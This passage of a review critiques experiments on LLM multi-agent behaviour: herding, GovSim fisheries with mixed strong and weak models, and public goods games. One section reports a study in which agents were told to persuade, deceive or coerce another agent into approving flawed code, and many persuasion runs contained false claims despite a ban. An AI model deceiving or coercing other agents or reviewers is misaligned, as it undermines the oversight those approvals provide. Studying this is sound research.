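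*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same divergence to measure the influence of a whole crowd. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose among 48 unfamiliar songs without seeing what others had recommended. Then 16 other populations, each with 720 agents, saw running totals of recommendations, and for half of these populations the list was also sorted by popularity. Seeing the totals changed the distribution of recommendations for every model. Models without reasoning training moved 2.4 times as far from the independent choices as reasoning models did, and 3.2 times as far when the list was sorted. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to move less.

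Those results suggest that weaker models follow a crowd more readily. But each population ran on a single model, so the agents were following copies of themselves. The results don't show whether a weak model would follow a few strong ones in the same way.

### Telling an agent to influence another

Experimenters can also decide which agents try to influence others. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith and colleagues had one agent ask a second to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. In some runs, they told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the second. In baseline runs, they told it to present the request and accept the decision.

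The effect of assignment compares all runs that had the instruction, including those in which the agent refused to carry it out, with all baseline runs. The effect among attempts keeps only runs in which the agent tried the assigned method without breaking certain other rules, and compares them with baseline runs in which it made no attempt.

Suppose there are 100 runs of each kind, and the target approves 10 of the baseline requests. With the instruction, the agent attempts influence in 40 runs and refuses in 60. The table gives two invented outcomes.

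| | Refusals have nothing to do with the request | Agent refuses when the request is hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the 40 runs with an attempt | 20 | 20 |
| Approvals in the 60 runs with a refusal | 6 | 0 |
| Effect of assignment | 26% − 10% = 16 points | 20% − 10% = 10 points |
| Effect among attempts | 50% − 10% = 40 points | 50% − 10% = 40 points |
| Effect of assignment divided by the share of attempts | 16 / 0.4 = 40 points | 10 / 0.4 = 25 points |

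If refusals are unrelated to the request, both estimates are right: giving this agent the instruction raises approvals by 16 points, and an actual attempt raises them by 40. If the agent refuses whenever the request is hopeless, the effect among attempts is misleading, because all 10 requests that would have succeeded anyway are among the 40 that the agent chose to push. Those 40 would have had a 25% approval rate without any pressure. The attempt added 25 points, as shown in the bottom row.

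That figure is called the complier average causal effect, and Smith and colleagues report it as a check. It uses every run, so it avoids the bias from choosing which runs to keep. For coercion, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its runs, they estimate the effect of assignment at about 6 points, the effect among attempts at 15 and the complier effect at 9.5.

The complier effect is reliable only if the instruction changes the target's decision solely through the attempt. The experiment's stopping rule broke that condition. Baseline runs ended at the target's first decision, but runs with the instruction continued until the target approved or the conversation reached eight turns, which gave the target up to four chances to say yes. A target that approved 10% of requests at random would approve 34% of them given four independent chances, even if the agent had no influence. Real decisions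 in one conversation are not independent, because a target that has just said no will probably say it again. Even so, approval rates in runs with an instruction but no attempt were higher than the baseline, by 6 percentage points for coercion and 18 for deception. Smith and colleagues think the extra turns explain part of this. A fairer baseline would let the agent submit the same neutral request up to four times.

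Assigning an agent a method of influence measures the effect of the instruction, which can differ from the effect of the method because agents don't always follow the instruction. In the approval tasks, more than half of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, although the instruction forbade making things up. Asking the target what changed its mind doesn't establish which method worked either, since none of the approvals that mentioned a threat gave the threat as the reason.

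### Predicting teamwork from games

All these designs measure behaviour in one setting, and an agent that cooperates in a game may behave differently on a real task. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether behaviour in games predicts performance on real tasks. The study put 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, through six economic games and recorded each model's average behaviour. The same models then ran small research projects. Four teams of two or three agents prepared data, built a model, evaluated it and wrote a report, all on one shared budget. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

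The table shows how the scores change when a model does one standard deviation more of a given behavior in a game, after adjusting for size, reasoning training and three ability tests.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions to avert a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
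| Withdrawals from a shared pool to fund one's own part of a joint product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Taking from a common pool when players can fine each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributions to the group's public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The table in Kumar and colleagues' paper supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that cooperative profiles robustly predict how well teams perform. Models that contributed more to the public good produced less accurate and less complete reports. In the common-pool game, which is the closest to the fishery, models that took more produced higher-quality reports. Only withdrawals for the joint product are related in the same direction to all three scores, and they are an awkward measure of cooperation because withdrawing less can mean either showing restraint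 or leaving the team short of what it needs. The project succeeds with the fewest units if everyone withdraws 6, but fails if everyone withdraws 5.

The two common-pool rows also look suspicious because the games are nearly the same, yet their links with quality are very large and have opposite signs. Models that take a lot in one game probably take a lot in the other, and a regression can then split that one tendency into two large numbers that mostly cancel out. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game behaviour separately from the project scores, the numbers shrank to +0.418 and −0.261.

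The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and project conditions, but a model's game behaviour is the same in all of its projects, so there are only 41 cases to compare. The regression has no term for other differences between models, which probably makes its margins of error too narrow. Kumar and colleagues describe the links as predictive, not causal, because some unmeasured ability could improve both play and reports.

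The games are still attractive as a screening tool because they are quick to run. One pass through all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for a single research project. But every team in the study consisted of copies of a single model, so a profile describes how a model behaves with copies of itself. Predicting how a strong model affects weaker ones would require running the games in mixed groups, followed by projects with the same mix.

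## Strong and weak models managing a shared fishery

Curvo and colleagues added the most direct test of whether a strong model improves a weak one at the lake to their replication of GovSim. They changed the code so that each of the five fishers could run on a different model. This let them test whether a model that does well in groups of its own copies could keep a weaker one from emptying the lake, and whether a weaker one could make a stronger one play worse. They had about 70 hours of computing time and paid the fees for commercial models themselves.

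### Five mixed groups

The weak model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The strong models were DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. All three date from 2024. "Strong" here means only that five copies of the model kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing for a year. The agents had GovSim's standard instructions, with no hint about sustainable catches.

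| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Survival time (months) | Catch per agent (tons) | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 12.0 | 119.4 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 95.9 | 79.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 | 43.1 | 35.9% | 84.7% | 40.0% |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 | 24.0 | 20.0% | 68.6% | 60.0% |
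| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.3 | 23.6 | 19.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 12.0 | 120.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 | 32.3 | 26.9% | 91.9% | 68.9% |

Four DeepSeek-V3 agents kept the fishery from collapsing when the fifth agent was GPT-4o-mini, although every agent caught about a fifth less than agents did in an all-DeepSeek-V3 group. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run lasted the full year and the others ended after three and four months. With three or four, the fishery collapsed almost at once. GPT-4-turbo did much worse than DeepSeek-V3 when grouped with a single GPT-4o-mini agent. Five GPT-4-turbo agents played perfectly, but when GPT-4o-mini replaced one of them, the fishery lasted less than four months instead of twelve.

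The methods section describes five runs for each new experiment, but the results come from three. Even when all three runs survived, the true survival rate could still be as low as about 30%, at the 95% confidence level. The difference between groups with one and two weak agents could also be due to chance. All three runs with one weak agent survived, compared with one of the three runs with two. If the number of weak agents made no difference, chance would produce this split of the four survivals one time in five. The gap between the DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo groups is harder to attribute to chance, because every DeepSeek-V3 run lasted twelve months and no GPT-4-turbo run lasted more than four.

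### From 20 tons to 10

Curvo and colleagues print two conversations from groups with one weak agent. Both follow a January in which four DeepSeek-V3 agents (John, Kate, Jack and Emma) catch 10 tons each and a GPT-4o-mini agent (Luke) catches 20. In the shorter conversation, John warns that the lake will shrink if everyone starts catching more and proposes a limit of about 10 tons each. Luke replies that it caught 20 tons in order to get ahead, agrees that the lake could not recover if everyone did the same, and offers to catch 10 if the others do too.

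In the longer one, John only asks why Luke took 20 tons and suggests making a plan. Luke answers that 20 seemed a good balance between its own catch and the lake's future, and is then the first to suggest a limit. Kate proposes that all five catch 10 tons each, which would leave 50 tons to double to 100. The others agree. In February, Emma catches 6 tons and everyone else, including Luke, catches 10.

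Kate's calculation is right for a full lake, but the lake held only 80 tons in February, when an equal sustainable share was 8 tons. Luke had halved its catch but was still taking too much. Even with Emma's smaller catch, the stock fell to 68 tons in March. Every run of this mix lasted the full year, so the group must have cut its catches again later. The strong agents probably made much of the reduction, since Curvo and colleagues report that they fished less than their share when the stock had to recover.

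The longer conversation may also come from the worst of the three runs. An over-usage of 6.1%, with the reported standard deviation of 7.7, corresponds to 11 excessive catches among 180, with one in each of two runs and nine in the third. If the limit is an equal share of what the lake can sustain that month, the run with this conversation already had five excessive catches by the end of February (Luke's 20 tons and four catches of 10), so it must be the run with nine. In the other two runs, the agents apparently went below 10 tons each as soon as they had talked.

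### When talk comes too late

The next table is illustrative, except for its last column. In the illustration, every weak agent takes 20 tons in January and every strong one takes 10. All five then take 10 tons a month, as the agents in the conversation agreed.

| Weak agents | Tons left after the January catch | Stock in February | Equal sustainable share in February | Months the lake lasts at 10 tons each | Reported months with DeepSeek-V3 |
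|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 8 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 | 1.0 |

With three weak agents, the strong ones cannot save the lake even if they stop fishing. The February stock of 40 tons can sustain a total catch of 20, but three weak agents that keep to the agreed 10 tons each take 30. Discussion would have to bring each weak agent's catch below 7 tons while the strong agents caught nothing. With four weak agents, the limit falls to 2.5 tons each, so even an agent that made the large concession of halving its catch would still take far too much.

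With one weak agent, a group that keeps to 10 tons loses the lake in its fourth month, close to the 3.7 months that the GPT-4-turbo groups lasted on average. About 80% of catches in the illustration are excessive, compared with a reported 69%. The GPT-4-turbo groups may therefore have failed because they kept to a limit suited to a full lake, even if GPT-4o-mini did what they asked. Five GPT-4-turbo agents averaged exactly 120 tons each, which is what agents get by taking 10 tons every month. That limit is ideal while the lake is full but leads to collapse when it holds 80 tons. DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same on its own, so the same-model results did not show that only one of the two models would adjust.

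After a January catch of 60 tons, a group can end the year with 118 tons per agent if each agent takes 6 tons in February and 10 a month after that. If each agent instead takes 8 tons a month, which holds the lake at 80 tons, the total is 100 per agent. The four DeepSeek-V3 agents and their weak partner averaged 95.9, so they kept the fishery from collapsing but did not restore it quickly and then fish it fully.

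The catches reported for groups with three or four weak agents are too high for their survival times. If five agents empty the lake in the first month, they share 100 tons, an average of 20 each. But the group with three weak agents has a survival time of exactly 1.0 month and a catch of 24.0 tons per agent. In the illustration, agents average 24 tons if the lake lasts into February and they then take all 40 remaining tons, but that run would count as two months. The group with four weak agents has a similar discrepancy, with a catch of 23.6 tons per agent. So do several same-model groups, including Llama-2-13B, with 32.7 tons in one month. The analysis may have counted the catches that agents requested instead of those they received.

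If the survival times are right and the strong agents took 10 tons each in January, the three weak agents must have taken more than 25 tons each. In a group of five GPT-4o-mini agents, each took exactly 20. The stronger partners can't have caused this difference, because no agent had yet spoken or seen a catch, and all had the same instructions. GPT-4o-mini's catches therefore seem to vary somewhat for other reasons, so a change in a handful of runs is weaker evidence of influence.

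### Guidance or information

Curvo and colleagues conclude that the strong models guided the weaker one towards sustainable fishing through communication. GPT-4o-mini's catch did fall between January and February, and the conversation may well have caused the drop. But groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini never reach February, so we can't compare its February catch with and without stronger partners. The greedy newcomer in Piatti and colleagues' fishery also cut its catch after talking with agents that ran on its own model, so this kind of change does not require a stronger partner.

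The strong agents also passed on information that GPT-4o-mini can use when given it directly. Piatti and colleagues wrote a universalization sentence for the fishery: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month." They define F as the sustainable catch for the whole group, which is 50 tons at a full lake. In practice F seems to have been each agent's share, because the polluted-river version uses 10 widgets per factory owner. When Curvo and colleagues gave the fishery sentence to five GPT-4o-mini agents, survival time rose from 1 month to 12 and every agent caught 120 tons, the perfect score.

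One line of text therefore helped GPT-4o-mini more than four strong partners did. The line had an advantage over their advice because the agents had it before the January catch, before any discussion, and because the software recalculates F every month. With 80 tons in the lake, the line would have given a figure of 8 tons, while Kate gave 10.

The line does not help every model. The table gives survival times in the fishery, in months, from both studies.

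| Model | Piatti and colleagues, without the line | With the line | Curvo and colleagues, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | not tested | 1.0 | 12.0 |
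| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The Llama-2 models hardly responded to the line, so a strong agent explaining the same calculation would probably have had little success with them either. Somewhat stronger models gained the most. GPT-4o was already sustaining the fish population but fishing too cautiously, and in both studies the number in the line raised its catch from about 71 tons per agent to more than 115.

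GPT-4o-mini also managed a shared resource without being given any number when Curvo and colleagues reversed the game. Five housemates had to clear away trash that would otherwise pile up until the house became unlivable, a problem the researchers describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months in every run, without a strong partner or the universalization line. Nearly every other model passed too, so the trash game may be easier. Still, GPT-4o-mini's overfishing does not look like a fixed trait that only a better model can correct.

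The strong agents may still have influenced the others. Passing on a calculation is a form of persuasion, and a group may well need a member that makes the calculation unprompted. It is unclear, though, whether the sender's ability matters once the message has been written. Experimenters could test this by having a GPT-4o-mini agent send Kate's message word for word. They could also run the mixed groups without messages, as *Theory of Scene* (2026) does with GovSim, so that agents see the stock and everyone's past catches but cannot read anything the others write. If Luke's catch still fell to 10, the conversation would not be the cause.

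The study of mixed fisheries lacks a useful control found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In that experiment, 16 agents running on the same model each had a job to finish and chose between two servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Some groups received 69 extra words explaining that the server could recover, while others received a reminder, similar in length, of rules they already had. In one version of the test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the agents missed 61% of deadlines with the basic instructions, 52% with the reminder and 7% with the explanation. The content of the extra text therefore mattered much more than its length. An equivalent of the reminder in the fishery study would be a strong agent that chats pleasantly about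 fishing but never mentions a limit.

Ezaki and colleagues also found that shared information can lead a group to act too uniformly. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents with the explanation saw a record of one successful request to the recovered server, all nine remaining agents chose that server, which could serve only six of them. The other server had room for two but went unused. At the lake, an equal catch for everyone is a good solution, so agents can all act on the same message. On a task that requires agents to do different things, one persuasive message from a strong agent could make the group perform worse.

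### What newer models need

Two other replications of GovSim suggest that newer models depend less on this kind of help. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. They also compared prompts at several levels of abstraction, including one based on the veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Explicit limits helped older models a lot, while newer models coped better when the limit was only implied.

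Silverio et al. tested recent small open models and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, sustained the resource. This contradicts the original finding that only the largest models can. Silverio et al. also tried kinds of social reasoning other than universalization, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

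The two replications differ slightly on how much newer models need to be given a numerical catch limit, perhaps because they tested different models. Both suggest that the GPT-4o-mini results may not apply to a small model from 2026. A model that can calculate the limit alone needs less guidance from a strong partner. It could still exceed the limit even after calculating it correctly, and no experiment has tested whether a strong partner can prevent that in a mixed fishery.

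### The cost of a mixed group

Curvo and colleagues hope that mixed groups will save resources, but their January 2025 prices do not support this for the mix that worked, because its strong model was the cheaper one. An average run cost $0.08 with DeepSeek-V3, $0.14 with GPT-4o-mini and $6.60 with GPT-4-turbo. The table below assumes that these prices are for a full year and that each agent accounts for a fifth of them.

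| Group | Estimated cost of 12 months | Catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | $0.08 | 119.4 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | $0.09 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | $0.10 | 43.1 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | $6.60 | 120.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | $5.31 | 32.3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini with the universalization line | $0.14 | 120.0 |

Replacing a DeepSeek-V3 agent with GPT-4o-mini raises the cost slightly and lowers the catch by a fifth. Replacing a GPT-4-turbo agent would save a fifth of a full year's cost, but the fishery collapses before the year ends. Adding one line to the instructions of five GPT-4o-mini agents would have been the best way to avoid paying for GPT-4-turbo, since it gives the same catch for about 2% of the price.

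The proposal looks better on electricity use. Curvo and colleagues estimate that the successful mix used 559 watt-hours, a quarter less than the average of about 750 for their three experiments with DeepSeek-V3 alone, though it also caught a fifth less fish. The researchers based these estimates on the amount of text the models processed because they could not measure the companies' hardware.

Mixing strong and weak models could still save money if the strong model is much more expensive, the weak one can't use a simple hint, and the strong one adjusts to the weak one's mistakes. The GPT-4-turbo groups met the first condition but apparently not the third.

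### Mixed groups of newer models

Later GovSim studies, including Rehm's work and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, have used one model per group, and no one seems to have repeated the mixed-model fishery experiment with current models. The closest experiment of 2026 uses a different game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 six-player games with two models per group in every possible split, using five models and three levels of risk.

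Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a probability that the players know. An equal share is 2 units a round. Players see all past payments but can't send messages, so they can influence each other only through what they pay.

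When playing only with copies of themselves, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B agents reached it in only 2%. Qwen typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When five Gemini agents played with one Qwen agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because five payments of 20 and one of 18 total 118, which is short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did better with a Qwen agent because the Claude agents tended to pay slightly more than their share.

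Like GPT-4-turbo at the lake, Gemini had a perfect record when playing with copies of itself and followed a fixed rule that made no allowance for another player's shortfall. But the players at the lake had several months to react, while Qwen missed its payment in the final round, when nobody could make up for it.

A single generous agent could also help a weak group succeed. Grok 4.20, from xAI, contributed about 35 units per game, far more than its share. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents was enough for the group to succeed in most games without any change in Qwen's behavior, again because the total contribution was high enough (five times 18 plus 35 is 125). Grok was not stronger in every respect, though. When it played with its own copies, it kept contributing after the pool was full and lost 80% of the best achievable payoff.

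As at the lake, a small change to the instructions affected the weak model more than any partner did. The standard prompt hints twice at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues deleted the hints, Qwen's average payment in groups of its own copies rose from 18 to 35 units, and its groups began to reach the target, although they now paid far too much. Both games show that a weak model's failure can depend on a few words, so researchers should vary the wording before crediting a partner with the improvement.

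The clearest sign of one model changing another's behaviour in these games is an unwelcome one, which is that all of Grok's partners except Qwen contributed less as the number of Grok agents grew. With five Grok agents in the group, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 20, and Gemini and Claude also contributed less than an equal share. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped once the pool was full, which is sensible, but Luna contributed less from the beginning and let its generous partners cover the difference.

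Within any one group, the agents that contribute less end up with more, which could mislead a developer who keeps the highest earners. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents switch to the models used by higher earners. With a single group of six, this copying favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because Qwen agents were often grouped together and missed the target.

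## Groups where the stronger reasoner cooperates less

In the fishing game, GPT-4o-mini overfished while the stronger models held back. Public goods games often show the opposite pattern, with reasoning models contributing less than models that answer directly, and groups earning less when they include more reasoning models. The main evidence comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, in which Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested both kinds of model separately and then mixed them in groups. "Stronger" here means the reasoning model, whether or not it plays the game better.

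### One decision, with and without reasoning

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a common project. The project doubles the total and splits it equally, so a contribution of 100 returns 50 points to each player, including the contributor. Everyone ends with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does. The prompt sets no goal and describes future interaction as uncertain.

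Each model made this decision 100 times. The models also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can give 100 points to a partner, who receives double, and a dictator game, in which a player chooses how many of 100 points to give a partner who has none. Each arrow points from the figure for the model without reasoning to the figure for the model with reasoning.

| Models | Contributed to the public good | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given in the dictator game |
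|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

Cooperation fell in all 15 comparisons, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning still contributed 93% of the time, far more often than DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning. The developer therefore mattered at least as much as whether the model used reasoning.

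GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone, varying how it reached its answer. When they made it write out five or six reasoning steps, its contribution rate fell by roughly 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 57.7%. The reflection test is weaker evidence because GPT-4o already contributed 96% of the time, so almost any change in its answers would lower the rate.

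The o1 model also enforced cooperation less often than GPT-4o. When one player took points from another, o1 paid to punish the taker in 59% of trials and GPT-4o in 98%. This difference did not hold across developers. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with reasoning punished takers slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts did.

### GPT-4o and o1 in the same group

Li and Shirado then formed groups of four agents from GPT-4o and o1 in all five possible proportions, and ran 100 ten-round games with each. The agents could not talk to each other. After each round, an agent saw how many of the others had contributed and how much it had earned, but not which ones had contributed. Its conversation history included the earlier rounds, but it did not know how many remained. An agent could therefore influence the others only by changing the number of contributions they saw.

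Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740, and earnings fell with each additional o1 agent. The paper calls these figures total payoffs, but they can't include the points that players start with, because four players who never contributed would still have 4,000 points between them after ten rounds. The figures fit the group's gain above that floor, which can be at most 4,000. If so, the GPT-4o groups captured 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 18.5%, and their total payoffs were 7,932 and 4,740 points. The o1 groups' total would then be about 40% lower than the GPT-4o groups', rather than the 80% lower implied by treating the reported figures as totals.

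In the mixed groups, the two models influenced each other. GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time at first but less as the rounds went on, and its rate fell faster when the group had more o1 agents. The o1 agents began at about 20% and contributed modestly more when grouped with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate started at 57.5% and ended below 50%, so GPT-4o's rate must have fallen by more than o1's rose.

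This is better evidence of influence than the mixed fisheries provide. Groups of GPT-4o alone kept contributing at a very high rate for all ten rounds, which gives a baseline for its behavior without o1. There were also 100 runs of each mix instead of three, and no chat to complicate the interpretation. But GPT-4o was reacting to low contributions, much as the conditional cooperators in Zurich did, and it had no information about how well its partners could reason. A simple program that contributed in one round out of five might have had the same effect. Li and Shirado did not test such a program, so their experiment shows the influence of free riding but not whether o1's reasoning ability added to it.

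### Why o1 gains while its group loses

Everyone in a group receives the same payout from the project, so a player who keeps its points finishes the round 100 points ahead of one who contributes. The next table shows each player's expected points in a single round if GPT-4o contributes 95% of the time and o1 20%, as they did at the start.

| Group | Each GPT-4o agent | Each o1 agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
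| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | none | 195 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 176.3 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 157.5 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 138.8 |
| 4 o1 | none | 120 | 120 |

Within any mixed group, o1 earns 75 points more than GPT-4o. Replacing one GPT-4o agent with o1 raises that player's earnings by 37.5 points and lowers each of the other three players' earnings by 37.5. If four people each chose a model to play for them, that choice would itself be a public goods game. Each person would earn more with o1 whatever the others picked, but if all four picked o1, each would get 120 points instead of the 195 they would get if all four picked GPT-4o.

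Groups with more o1 agents would earn less even if no agent reacted to another. Influence makes the later rounds worse for o1 too, because once GPT-4o contributes less, o1 has less to free-ride on. In a group with two of each model, an o1 agent starts at 195 points, the same as a member of an all-GPT-4o group, but falls behind as its group's contributions decline. Li and Shirado found that o1 tended to earn more than its GPT-4o partners "at least in early rounds", before the two models' contribution rates drew closer together.

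It is also doubtful that o1 was calculating its own interest well. Suppose it plays with three GPT-4o agents that keep contributing as long as it does. It would then earn 200 points a round by contributing every round. If it kept its points instead, it would earn 250 in the first round, but less than 200 once the others contributed less than two-thirds of the time. A more far-sighted selfish player might have contributed to keep GPT-4o contributing.

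### Free riders with a choice of rules

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would spend tokens to enforce cooperation over a longer game. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally among that group's members. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away from the target.

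The agents could not communicate. They saw what everyone had done in earlier rounds, but under labels that changed each round, so no agent could build a reputation. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully, and 40 if everyone free-rode. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of choices that were free-riding | Average earnings per round |
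|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

All five reasoning configurations contributed less than any of the four ordinary models, but only the two o1 models free-rode more than half the time. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a middling amount and did not adapt. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, which fits poorly with the claim that reasoning itself reduces cooperation, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

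High-effort o3-mini has the lowest earnings in the table even though it contributed more than the other reasoning models. Based on contributions alone, each agent should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the difference, because each token spent on it reduces the group's total by four, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

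Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the agents to explain their choices. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model, wrote that contributing everything would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. The claim about its own earnings is wrong before any rewards are counted, because with all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gives it. Llama also cited the effect on how others would reward and punish it, and explanations like these may not reflect what drives a choice. Still, ordinary models may be generous partly because they misunderstand the incentives.

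All the agents in each group used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether, in a mixed group, o1-mini would have lowered Llama's contributions or Llama would have raised o1-mini's.

### When partners change the total but not the rule

Such results need careful reading, because what a model pays can depend far more on its partners' payments than on the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues tested their mixed groups in a collective-risk game, in which six players must together pay 120 units into a pool over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. They also ran 1,000 games in which one model played with five scripted partners. For four of the five models, the partners' fixed payments accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what the model paid. The level of risk, including any interaction with the type of partner, accounted for at most 5%.

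The partners clearly mattered, but the models failed to adjust to the incentives, which is what the title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* refers to. Four of the five models paid in even when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. Several could say correctly which strategy paid better at a given risk, yet paid the same amount anyway. In the scripted games, models played optimally only 186 times out of 1,000, always when an equal share happened to be the best choice.

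The next table gives the total each model paid over a game, where an equal share is 20 units. Paying nothing was the best response in both columns, because the pool could not reach the target in the first and would reach it without the model's payments in the second.

| Model | With five partners that always pay 0 | With five partners that always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
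| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Gemini's totals are compatible with a single rule of contributing about 2 units a round until the outcome is certain. Under that rule, the outcome is certain by the end of the sixth round in both cases, because by then the pool has either reached 120 or can no longer reach it. The partners affected when Gemini stopped contributing, but perhaps not how it decided to stop. This resembles the way agents at the lake influence each other through the fish stock.

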